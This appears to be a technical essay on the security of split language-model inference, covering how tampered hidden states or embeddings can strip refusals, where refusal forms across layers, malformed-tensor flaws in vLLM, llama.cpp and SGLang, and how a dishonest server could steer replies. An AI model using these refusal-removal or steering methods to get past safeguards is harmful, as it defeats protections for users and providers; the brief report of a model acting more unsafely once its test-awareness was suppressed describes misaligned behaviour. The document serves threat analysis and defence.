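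An open-weight model behind filters falls between these cases. The user can download the same model and run it without filters, so tampering gives them no ability that they couldn't have at home. The provider bears the loss, because its hardware serves requests that its safeguards would otherwise have stopped. The user can also develop an attack on a private copy, where they have full access to gradients, and it should work on the server if the server runs the public weights unchanged.

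| | Could the user alter the model at home? | Can the user compute gradients through the server's layers? | What tampering adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model is open-weight, with no filters | Yes, given the hardware | Yes | Someone else's computing power |
| The server's layers are secret | No | No | Possibly replies that no prompt would get |
| An open-weight model runs behind filters | Yes, and without the filters | Yes, if the server runs the public weights | The provider's computing power, for requests it meant to block |

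The attack is therefore easiest to build in the cases where the user gains least from it. It might help most when the model is secret, but the user then has to build it with very little information about the model.

### What researchers found when they changed refusal from the inside

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they compared the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that controlled refusal. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the hidden states at every layer and token position. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B then refused a request for three health benefits of yoga, on the ground that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction lowered scores on tests of general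 ability by less than 1% on average, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models.

The table compares text attacks with removing the model's refusal direction, using the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded. PAIR is a text attack that needs no access to the model's weights. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to each request. The last two columns show the results when the refusal direction is removed at every layer.

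| Model | No attack | PAIR | GCG | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 58.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 51.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 54.5 | not tested | 78.0 | 79.2 |

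With the system prompt in place, altering the hidden states of the Llama-2 models did worse than GCG at every size, and worse than PAIR on the two larger models. On Qwen 7B and 14B it was level with GCG and well ahead of PAIR. The comparison slightly favours text attacks, because PAIR and GCG work on each request separately, while removing the direction is one change for all requests. The table has no figures for text attacks without the system prompt, so it is unclear how much of the jump in the last column is due to the missing prompt. Still, these results do not seem to show that access to hidden states beats a good text attack in general.

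A text attack and removing the refusal direction by hand can have similar results, perhaps because both suppress the same internal signal. Arditi and colleagues took a string of nonsense tokens that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests, and examined the model's states as it processed the requests with the string. The signal along the refusal direction, normally strong for such requests, had dropped to about the level of harmless ones. The attention heads that contributed most to that direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The researchers checked this with only one string and one model.

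In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) changed only the model's input. They added freely chosen vectors after the embeddings of a harmful request and used gradients to adjust them until the model began to comply. On open models of 7 billion parameters, this worked for every request in the set on every model except Vicuna, where it worked for 99.4% with one vector. These figures count a request as a success if any attempt during the search succeeded. When they counted only the first reply that began as intended, one result fell from 100% to 68.5%. They judged success mainly by the absence of refusal phrases, which can count nonsense as compliance, so they also ran a toxicity classifier. Its scores rose significantly for most of the models.

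Vectors that Schwinn and colleagues fitted to half of the requests worked on close to 100% of the other half, by the more generous count. The vectors also recovered more facts than direct questions did from models that developers had trained to forget those facts. A dishonest user could therefore get past refusals and extract information that a provider relies on such training to keep out of a split model.

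Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because a request is too vague, and found a different direction for each. Pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing directions left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

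Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, but closed models can also be changed in this way. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe replies in standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour became more common, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. Anthropic could do this because it holds all the weights.

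All of these experiments assumed full access to the model, meaning both knowledge of the weights and the ability to change states at every layer. A device with only a few layers lacks full access, but not every experiment needed both parts of it. Removing the refusal direction does need both, and a device can't achieve it by altering the states it sends, because the server's layers would keep writing the direction back. The attack by Schwinn and colleagues needs the weights to compute gradients, but it changes only the input, which the device controls. A user who has the weights of an open model could therefore compute the altered input vectors locally, and the split itself would not stop them from working. If the model's weights were secret, the user would have no way to compute these vectors.

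### Where refusal forms, and where the cut falls

Engineers usually cut a model after its first few layers. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses three places to cut a 32-layer model: after layer 2 or 3, around layers 12 to 16, and near layer 30. It calls the middle cut the worst of both worlds, because the states there already hold a lot of context that an eavesdropper could reconstruct. The paper covers what the states reveal but not what the device could change. Studies of refusal are relevant to what the device could change, but they measure different things and at first seem to disagree.

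Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the hidden state at the last token across pairs of requests. In the first few layers, the states for a harmful and a normal request differed no more than those for two normal requests. A gap appeared in the middle layers, which they called safety layers (layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2 7B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini). When they multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 8B by 1.2, the number of harmful requests the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also found no separation in the lower layers and a steep rise in the middle ones.

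Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, disagree about the early layers. They studied 18 pairs of base models and their chat-trained versions, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. For every layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using what the layer's attention module or feed-forward network had added to the hidden state. Attention outputs already separated the two in early layers, even in the base models. Both findings can be right, because a trained classifier can pick up a pattern too faint to change the overall angle between two vectors. So a device running two layers may already send states that reveal whether a request is harmful, and a server could use them to watch for harmful requests without seeing any text.

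According to Weng and colleagues, chat training mostly affects the later layers. They measured how far each module's output moved the state towards words of refusal and away from words of compliance, and compared harmful with harmless requests. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the feed-forward networks' share of this movement before chat training and 64% afterwards. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found something similar by converting the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, into word predictions at each depth. In 17 refusals that contained the word "sorry", it was never the top prediction at the output of layer 18, but it was in 14 of them at the output of layer 22 and in all 17 at the output of layer 23. The paper warns that this shows where the word becomes the top prediction, not where the model settles on refusing.

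In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two open-weight models without the extra safety training, replaced some of their weights with those of a safety-trained counterpart, and counted refusals on up to 30 harmful requests per test set. Replacing all the feed-forward networks of the DeepSeek-based model brought back 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on the three sets. Replacing the first five layers brought back 1, 3 and 2 refusals in that model, and 1, 0 and 0 in the other, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. When Zong and colleagues added blocks of four feed-forward layers one at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, they chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches.

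The last five layers also produced few refusals, with 4, 2 and 7 for one model and none for the other. Li and colleagues had seen the same when they moved the second half of a chat-trained Llama-3 8B into its base version, which became better at answering questions but still refused nothing. So the late layers, where refusal words appear, can't produce a refusal by themselves. Most likely, the middle layers prepare a signal that the late layers turn into words. An experiment by Weng and colleagues supports this. When they changed attention outputs early in the model, its tendency to refuse shifted, and restoring the original outputs of the later feed-forward networks removed much of that shift.

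A cut after two of 32 layers leaves nearly all of this on the server and gives the device little information about what it would need to change. Arditi and colleagues selected refusal directions from between 26% and 78% of the way through the models, with a median of 56%, after excluding the last fifth of the layers from the search. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a direction found earlier would work. Its models apply the same layers several times in a loop. After one loop, a classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests almost as well as at full depth, but the refusal direction did not yet match the one used at full depth. The closest match, a cosine similarity of 0.842, was in the model that lost the least refusal behaviour when it ran fewer loops. Looped models may not be a good guide to ordinary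 ones, where each layer has its own weights.

Later layers can also weaken a change made before them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied refusal across languages in one model and added a vector for harmfulness at layer 10. The effect on refusal words had faded by the output at layer 18, and adding the vector at several layers did no better. This doesn't always happen, since Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by intervening at only one layer. Still, the result suggests that refusal is harder to change from layers far before the output.

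An early cut is still not safe, because the server's layers receive information about a request only through the states that the device sends. The device doesn't need access to the layers that write refusals if it can alter the information they use. This is difficult because the model needs much of the same information to answer the request. But the nonsense string on Qwen 1.8B shows that input can suppress the refusal signal and leave the request intelligible, and Schwinn and colleagues achieved this by altering the embeddings, which come before any layer has run. An early cut therefore does little to hinder an attacker who knows all the weights, and cut depth matters mainly against one who doesn't.

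If the model were cut in the middle instead, with 12 to 16 of its 32 layers on the device, the user would hold the layers that Zong and colleagues' searches chose first and most or all of Llama-2 7B's safety layers. That user could watch the refusal signal form and change it close to where it acts, without knowing the rest of the model. The refusal direction for Llama-2 7B came from layer 14. A deeper cut also puts more of the vendor's secret weights on the device, which gives vendors a second reason to keep the device's share small.

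The timing of the alteration matters as well as its depth. Weng and colleagues studied six chat models (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5) that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness could be read from the states throughout the reasoning, but the movement towards refusal stayed weak until the answer began, and then jumped. A dishonest user could therefore leave the reasoning alone and alter only the states at the start of the answer. In a U-shaped split, the user wouldn't need to alter any states, because the device picks the tokens and can skip the opening words of a refusal. Some ordinary services give users a similar power by letting them write the start of the reply.

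### No test on a split model

In no known published experiment does a device tamper with a split language model. Privacy studies such as Fan and Wang's instead concern a server that spies on the user. Huang and colleagues list reconstruction of the input as the main threat to partitioned models, and they recommend noise, encryption and a careful choice of where to split the model. These defences protect the user from the server or an eavesdropper, but encryption in transit and added noise do not stop a device from choosing what it sends.

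The closest research is on split fine-tuning, in which a client and a server train a divided model together. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes several attacks by dishonest clients. For example, a client that keeps injecting the same vector during training can teach the server's part of the model to associate it with an outcome the client chooses. The survey also covers dishonest servers, including one that replaces some of the client's uploaded states with poisoned ones generated from a model of the client's behaviour. These attacks show that one half of a divided model can be made to depend on bad vectors from the other half, but they work by making lasting changes to the weights. At inference the weights stay fixed, so a tampering device affects only its own conversation, through the server's cache, and has to get its result from a model that hasn't been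 trained to respond to its altered states.

When the server's layers are secret, the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on open models by people who could see and change every layer, and from studies suggesting that most of the computation behind refusals happens after a typical cut. I expect that tampering with the states after only two layers, without the server's weights, would work less well than the published attacks, and perhaps no better than patiently trying different typed prompts.

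### When the app is dishonest and the user is not

An honest user can also be running a dishonest app, because of a malicious developer, a hijacked update or a poisoned software library. The user is then the victim, and the gain from altering hidden states must instead be compared with what the app could do by rewriting the prompt.

An app with full control of the screen and keyboard gains very little from altering the states. It can already add instructions to the user's text before it reaches the model, change the reply or display a false one, and send copies of both the text and the reply to anyone. It can do the same with an ordinary chatbot.

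An app that adds a steering vector leaves less evidence than one that rewrites the prompt. When an app rewrites the prompt of an ordinary chatbot, the provider's log contains the rewritten version, and a user who complains could compare it with what they typed. A split server that recovered the text from the hidden states would also find the rewritten prompt. If the app had added a steering vector instead, the server would usually recover only the user's own words, as in Mishra and colleagues' tests, and people would tend to blame the model for the reply. A user might also uncover a hidden instruction by asking the model to repeat everything it was told, but a steering vector has no wording to repeat.

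Altered states matter more when the attacker controls only part of the app, such as the file that holds the device's layers or the library that runs them. Such a component has no access to the screen, so it has to act through the model. If it sees the tokens before embedding them, it can also rewrite the input by swapping or inserting tokens. Verma and colleagues group corrupted tokenizers with manipulated activations as attacks that need access that normally only an insider has. In a split model, the tokenizer and the first layers both ship to the phone, so a tampered app update could change either on every phone that installs it.

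The component's possible effects are uncertain for the same reasons as before, but making the model worse is probably easier than making it comply. Arditi and colleagues produced refusals of harmless requests by changing the states at a single layer, but had to change them at every layer to remove refusals. An attacker who wanted a rival's assistant to seem useless would therefore have the easier task, though inserting a sentence telling the model to decline everything might work just as well.

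## Malformed tensors that attack the serving software

A steering vector works only if the server's layers respond to it as intended, but an attacker can use a malformed tensor to exploit the server's software before those layers process it. Hidden states arrive as a stream of bytes, which ordinary software must convert back into a tensor (an array of numbers with a declared shape) before the model can use them. If that software has a flaw, a malformed message can crash the server or possibly run the attacker's code on it. This attack requires neither the model's weights nor knowledge of how the model refuses requests.

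### The simplest split

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, can accept prompts in a form that amounts to the smallest possible split. The client looks up the embeddings, and the server runs every layer. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a page of its manual, the client sends a tensor with one row per token and one column for each number in a hidden state, encoded as text inside an ordinary web request. The server has the embedding table too, so it can embed the tokens of its own reply and needs nothing more from the client. A client that wants to tamper therefore gets one chance per request, instead of one per token as in a deeper split.

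That opportunity covers the whole prompt. According to the manual, the model can process vectors outside its vocabulary, and Schwinn and colleagues got past refusals in open models using only this kind of access. In one version of the interface, the client also supplies everything a chat service normally adds around the user's text, including the system prompt. In the other, the server adds the chat formatting.

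NVIDIA offers the same interface in its Dynamo and NIM serving packages. Its *Prompt Embeddings*, written for Dynamo, describes the interface as a gain in privacy because the text never reaches the inference server. The gain is small if the client sends plain embeddings, because each one is a row of a table that the server also holds, and the server can recover the text by looking up the rows. NIM supports the interface only through vLLM, so it depends on vLLM's code for reading tensors.

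### What can go wrong while reading a tensor

PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to handle tensors, can store an array that is mostly zeros as a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. To rebuild the full array, the software sets aside memory for the declared shape and writes each number at its listed position. The sender chooses both the shape and the positions. If a position lies outside the array and the software doesn't check for this, it overwrites memory that holds something else.

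An attacker can also exploit the declared shape. vLLM's security guide, *Security*, warns that a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. By default, vLLM now checks the expanded size of an embedding payload before allocating memory and rejects anything over 2 GiB. That limit still allows 262,144 hidden states of 8 KB each.

Hidden states contain hardly any zeros, so an honest device has little reason to send a sparse tensor. A server built for split inference could refuse sparse tensors and accept only a plain block of numbers. For a 1,000-token prompt and a model with 4,096 numbers per state, the block would have to be exactly 8,192,000 bytes at 16 bits per number, and the server could reject any other length. Cunningham's message format, a short header followed by the hidden states, is close to this, although the server would still have to check the header. These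 checks don't stop a device from sending tampered values in a well-formed tensor.

### A repair in several stages

vLLM's developers disclosed the first serious flaw in this interface on 20 November 2025, under the number CVE-2025-62164. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) As their advisory explains, reprinted in OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 loaded clients' tensors without adequate validation. PyTorch does not check sparse tensors by default, so a malformed one could make the server write outside the intended memory. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code on it. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw, which scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Both the advisory and the official record in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, describe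 code execution only as a possibility.

An older page of vLLM's manual shows that the feature already had a switch. According to the advisory, though, anyone with access to the interface could exploit the flaw. The server apparently loaded clients' tensors even when the switch was off, so operators who had never used the feature were exposed as well. It is less clear how much access an attacker needed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the interface as unauthenticated, but Red Hat scored the flaw as requiring some low-level access. Both can be right, depending on how an operator sets up the server. vLLM's access key is optional, and its developers warn that the key protects only some of the server's addresses, while others give access to the same inference functions without a key.

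From version 0.11.1, the server loaded embeddings only if the operator had enabled the feature, which was off by default. In January 2026, the developers acknowledged in a second advisory, reprinted in OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), that this fix was insufficient. It protected operators who didn't need the feature, probably most of them, but attackers could still crash servers that had it enabled. Version 0.13.0 added the missing validation.

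The two advisories give different versions for when PyTorch turned off the checks by default. The first attributes this to a change in version 2.8.0, while the second dates it to around version 2.0 and gives speed as the reason. If the second is right, the mistake was mainly vLLM's, because it relied on a long-standing default when handling untrusted data.

The remaining flaw did not get its own identifier, CVE-2026-56340, until 20 June 2026. In the five months before that, a security scanner that relied on CVE numbers could have passed a server running version 0.12.0 with the feature switched on. In MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), Red Hat and VulnCheck, the company that registered the flaw, score its severity at 8.8. Government analysts at NVD counted only the loss of service and scored it at 7.5. The difference depends mostly on whether an attacker could use the memory corruption to run code, which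 neither advisory demonstrates.

In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) described a crash that needed no malformed tensor. On models that use a position encoding called M-RoPE, a request containing only embeddings shut down the whole server. In August, the developers disclosed that attackers could bypass the validation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557*, the check relied on a setting shared across the whole process, and embeddings arriving at the same time could interfere with it. MITRE gives this flaw a score of 6.3 on a newer version of the scale and lists only a limited loss of service as its effect.

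| Disclosed | Record | Affected versions of vLLM | Possible effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-62164 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Crash, possibly code execution | 8.8 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-56340 (numbered in June) | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0, with the feature on | Crash, possibly memory corruption | 8.8, or 7.5 by NVD's analysis |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-55514 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | Crash on some models | 6.5 |
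| August 2026 | CVE-2026-73557 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0, with the feature on | Limited loss of service | 6.3 |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) describes a similar flaw, in which image embeddings of the wrong shape crashed vLLM's engine. The suggested workarounds were to admit only trusted users or to accept only text, though accepting only text defeats the purpose of a model that reads images, according to the advisory. The flaw matters for designs in which a phone runs the image encoder and sends only its output.

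The manual for vLLM 0.13.0 already warned about the prompt-embeddings switch, and vLLM still gives the same warning: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" A company could follow that advice if its own machines sent the embeddings, but not if it sold split inference to the public, because any customer might be the attacker.

### What the attacker gains

Editing a prompt, or altering hidden states that the server reads correctly, can change only the reply in the user's own conversation. An attacker who uses a malformed tensor to run code on the server can access anything the serving process can. If the model is secret, that probably includes the weights of the server's layers, which the split was supposed to keep from users. The attacker could then compute gradients and remove the model's refusals on a private copy, getting around the main obstacle to tampering with a secret model.

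The same process handles other people's requests, so a memory leak can expose their data. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that an uploaded model file with false tensor sizes could make a server running Ollama, a program for running models locally, disclose its memory, including access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The researchers who found the flaw estimated that it affected more than 300,000 servers. It did not involve split inference, but it had a similar cause, because the software trusted a size that the sender had declared.

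Even a crash cuts off everyone the server is serving, which a single user normally could not do with a prompt. A crash may also be a more realistic threat than code execution. The first advisory presents code execution only as a possibility, while the July flaw let a simple request crash the server.

A service that accepts only text also has software that an attacker can target. Compared with such a service running the same program, a split model adds risk through the tensor reader, which is one more component that has to be free of flaws.

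### Other software that receives tensors

The closest parallel to a split model is a feature of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, that lets one machine hand part of the computation to another over a network. Before build b8492, anyone who could connect to the receiving machine could read and write its memory and run code on it without a password, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8.

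As with vLLM, the first fix left a second flaw in the same tensor-reading function, which Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* describes. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a third, which can crash the server, and lists the llama.cpp packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. The project's issue tracker automatically closed both reports for inactivity.

SGLang, another serving program, used pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions and executes them on loading. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that two parts of SGLang loaded pickle data from the network without checking who had sent it. One of them handles the output of encoders that run separately from the language model. Version 0.5.10 fixed both, but a similar flaw soon turned up elsewhere in the program. It had no patch when CERT/CC published *SGLang contains a vulnerable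 pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) in July, and the maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical uses of pickle in software from Meta, NVIDIA and Modular, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied code between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and vLLM fixed their versions between October 2024 and June 2025. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the CVE records confirm the main pattern.

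Most of these connections were meant to link machines belonging to one operator. Large models often run with successive layers on different machines in a data centre, which exchange hidden states much as a device and server would. According to vLLM's documentation, its traffic between machines is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network. A developer who reused that code to connect phones to a server would expose it to strangers, whom it was designed to exclude. Volunteer networks such as Petals accept hidden states from strangers by design, so they depend on a safe tensor reader more than most services do.

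### Has anyone used these flaws?

Public records show no attacks using the vLLM flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-62164, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164*, and none in its entries for CVE-2026-56340 and CVE-2026-73557. However, CISA made each entry within four days of the flaw's publication, so the entries are weak evidence about later attacks.

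By June 2026, the first llama.cpp flaw had not appeared in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and OpenCVE listed the estimated chance of attack as under 1%. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) reproduces CISA's assessment of one of the SGLang flaws, which records a proof of concept (a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw) but no active attacks.

Attackers do target AI-serving software. In June 2026, CISA confirmed that they were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different language models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the flaw let any authenticated user run commands on the host, and that it was the second LiteLLM flaw attacked in a month. The flaw did not involve tensors or hidden states. Attackers may have ignored the tensor flaws because few public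 servers have the relevant features switched on. If so, a popular split-inference service would make those flaws a more attractive target.

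## What a dishonest server gains from altering the states it returns

A dishonest server already runs most of the model, so it can tamper without exploiting a flaw in the serving software. What it can gain depends on whether it returns tokens, as in the two-part split, or hidden states, as in the U-shaped split.

### In the two-part split, the server already writes the reply

Because only tokens reach the device, any output the server gets by changing its own hidden states is one it could have sent without running the model. For example, the server could add a steering vector in its own layers so that the model recommends one brand of painkiller, but it could also send the same string of tokens directly.

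Steering might still be convenient, because one vector can shift millions of conversations without anyone editing them. But an ordinary chatbot provider can get the same effect with a hidden instruction or extra training. A split server can too, since it can process an instruction of its own and keep the result in its cache.

A server may also cheat to save money. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking language-model computations run on a network of strangers' machines, lists the ways a machine could cut its costs: running a smaller or compressed model, stopping early, or passing off stored or made-up hidden states as fresh ones. Splitting the model makes it a little harder to swap in an unrelated smaller one, which can't use hidden states from the large model's first layers. The server would have to recover the text from those states and run the small model on it. It could compress its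 share of the large model's layers, or skip some, without recovering the text. Either way, the user would notice only that the answers had got worse, as when an ordinary provider quietly changes its model.

### How the device turns a returned state into a token

In the U-shaped split, the device runs the last part of the model, so the server can influence the output only through the states it returns. In the simplest case, that last part is just the output head. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and hidden states of two numbers. The head's weights are (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. The device scores each token by multiplying each number in the state by the matching weight and adding the results. The correct state (1, 0) gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, so the device picks A. If the server sends (0.4, 0.6) instead, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.2, so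 the device picks B.

That assumes greedy decoding. If the device draws tokens at random, the altered state only shifts the odds. The usual rule raises the constant e to each score and divides by the total, which gives these probabilities:

| State sent | Score for A | Score for B | Greedy choice | Chance of B in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | A | 12% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 | B | 60% |
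| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | B | 88% |

Under greedy decoding, the model picks B when the second number exceeds the first. The server therefore needs a large change to flip the choice when the two numbers are far apart, but only a tiny one when they are nearly equal. A real head works the same way, with thousands of numbers per state and tens of thousands of tokens. It normally rescales each state first, so the server gains little by only scaling up the numbers.

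The server may be unable to make the device choose some tokens. Suppose a token C is added with weights (1, 1), exactly halfway between the other two. Its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never beat both of them, whatever state the device receives. Such tokens are probably rare when states have thousands of numbers, and an honest model decoding greedily could never pick them either. But because of them, the server in a U-shaped split has, if anything, slightly less choice over the text than a chatbot provider, who can send any token.

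### Why public final layers help the server

If the head is public, the server can multiply a state by it before sending the state, and so learn which token it will produce. The server can also predict the token when the device runs whole final layers, such as layers 30 and 31 in Cunningham's system. Those layers use only states that the server has sent, so the server can feed the same states to its own copy of the layers and reproduce the device's cache. Rounding differences between the machines could change the result when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

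If the device samples tokens at random, the server can predict only each token's probability. But if the server has a copy of the device's first layers, it can recover the chosen token from the next hidden state it receives.

A vendor that built the whole model has copies of the device's layers, and so does anyone who serves an unmodified open-weight model. If a user privately retrains the final layers, the server can no longer be certain what text its altered states will produce, but it probably keeps some influence over that text. It could run its layers on an edited version of the conversation and return the result, which lightly retrained final layers would probably decode into roughly the text the server intended.

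The clearest evidence that altered states can control a client's output comes from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*. They divided three open-weight models among five machines, kept the embedding layer and head on the client, and let one machine tamper with the states it passed on. Even when that machine was last in the chain, so that its states went straight to the client's head, accuracy on 30 maths problems fell to zero for all three models. The tampering made replies end early, which a server could also do by sending nothing. Shi and colleagues did not systematically test other kinds of failure, but they describe an earlier attack, ActivationBackdoor, that steers a divided model's output during inference only under certain conditions.

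### What this adds to writing the reply directly

The server in a U-shaped split has no more control over the text than an ordinary chatbot provider. Any advantage it has over such a provider comes from how people and programs treat text that a device appears to have written itself.

The device picks every token, so an app could truthfully tell the user that the phone produced the reply. A log on the phone would show the local head choosing each word. The statement and the log would be accurate, but they would mislead anyone trying to find out why the answer was wrong.

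Software on the device may also act on the reply. For example, a phone assistant might send a message whenever the model writes a command in a set format. A careful developer would distrust commands from a remote machine but might run the local model's commands unchecked. In a U-shaped split, the phone's own output head produces the command, even though the server chose it. The server's gain comes only from this difference in trust. If the assistant checks all commands alike, the server does no better than a provider who sends the command as text.

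Splitting the model also affects a company's network filter. A gateway that scans incoming replies, for example to block links to malicious sites, would have only vectors to scan.

Tampering doesn't help the server get past a filter on the device that checks the finished text. Altered states have to become tokens before they can affect anyone, and a malicious link contains the same characters however the head produced them. Tampering also doesn't help against permission checks on commands or a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. These protections work only if the device can run them and does so before the text reaches the user or the app.

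A false answer, however, may contain nothing that a filter would flag. Suppose a user asks whether a message is a scam. The server could alter one state so that the reply opens with "No" and compute everything after that correctly. The device embeds "No" as part of the conversation, and the model continues from there, quite possibly giving reasons for the answer. In a 300-token reply, the other 299 returned states would be exactly what the agreed computation gives for the text so far. In the two-part split, the server could do the same by changing one token.

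Even if a U-shaped split kept the text secret, the server would still have some control over the conversation. If the user has retrained the device's layers well enough to prevent inversion, the server can't tailor a reply to the question, but it could shift the tone or language of replies by adding the same vector to the states in every conversation. Akar's vector for German answers, for example, worked on most of the test prompts without being tailored to each one.

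### Whether a draft model on the device gives the change away

In speculative schemes such as HAT, the device can compare the reply with the guesses of its own small draft model.

The draft model doesn't limit the server, because the device accepts the server's result whenever it differs from the draft model's. An altered state looks to the device like an ordinary correction.

Whether the corrections reveal tampering depends on how often an honest server makes them too. Xie and colleagues note that small models do best on simple items such as pronouns, qualifiers and punctuation. A server trying to mislead someone would more likely change a name, a number or a verdict, but an honest server often corrects the draft model on words like these.

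Suppose, as a made-up example, that the draft model agrees with an honest server on 80% of tokens. In a 300-token reply they would disagree on about 60, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the disagreements are independent. One altered token raises the count to 61, which nobody could notice. The server would have to alter about 14 tokens that the draft model had guessed correctly to raise the count by two standard deviations.

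A rejected guess that the draft model was very sure of would be a better signal of tampering. HAT's device already computes the probabilities needed to check for this as it drafts. But a large model is sometimes right to overrule a confident small one. A device that refused such corrections would limit the server and lose some of the quality the large model provides.

The comparison is more useful against a server that skips computation. A server with a copy of HAT's adapter, which imitates the server's layers, could return the adapter's output instead of running those layers. The device's guesses would then match almost every time, so an acceptance rate near 100% would be a warning. Cunningham's lookahead scheme gives a weaker signal because most of its guesses fail even when the server is honest.

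### Altering returned tensors to learn more about the user's input

A server could also tamper with what it returns to make the device reveal more private data. The idea comes from split learning, the training counterpart of split inference. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a malicious server can take over the training and reconstruct the client's private data.

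In split learning, the client sends activations to the server, which returns gradients that the client uses to adjust its layers. Honest gradients make the model better at its task. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the server builds a pilot network, which sets a target form for the activations, and an inverse network, which turns activations of that form back into inputs. The server then sends forged gradients, which, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, come from a discriminator, a network that measures how far the client's activations are from the target. Each update moves the client's layers closer to the target, until the inverse network can reconstruct the private data from their activations.

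This attack works only if the device updates its weights, which stay fixed at inference. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), Politis and Pappas explain that the device sends one activation per token in both training and inference, but the server returns gradients only in training. So at inference, altered states can expose information only by changing what the device sends next.

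In some tasks, the server cannot use altered states to influence what the client sends next. *HiddenEcho* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) describes a system in which the client sends deliberately noisy embeddings, receives hidden states from selected server layers, and corrects them with a small module that also uses the clean embeddings. If the task is to classify a text, the client then computes the label itself. Altered states could make that label wrong, but the client sends nothing more after computing it.

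When the model generates text, a server could learn more about the prompt by altering the states it returns, because each returned state affects the next token, and the device sends back a hidden state for that token. The new state also depends on the prompt, through attention in the device's layers. If the server can already recover the prompt from the states it received at the start, the extra states add nothing. They might help the server if the device hides its states with noise. Suppose the model is split right after the embedding table, where a word has the same vector wherever it appears, and the device adds fresh noise each time. A server that got the model to repeat the prompt in its reply could average the noisy copies of each vector, and four copies would halve the noise. But the user would see the repetition unless the app hid that part of the reply.

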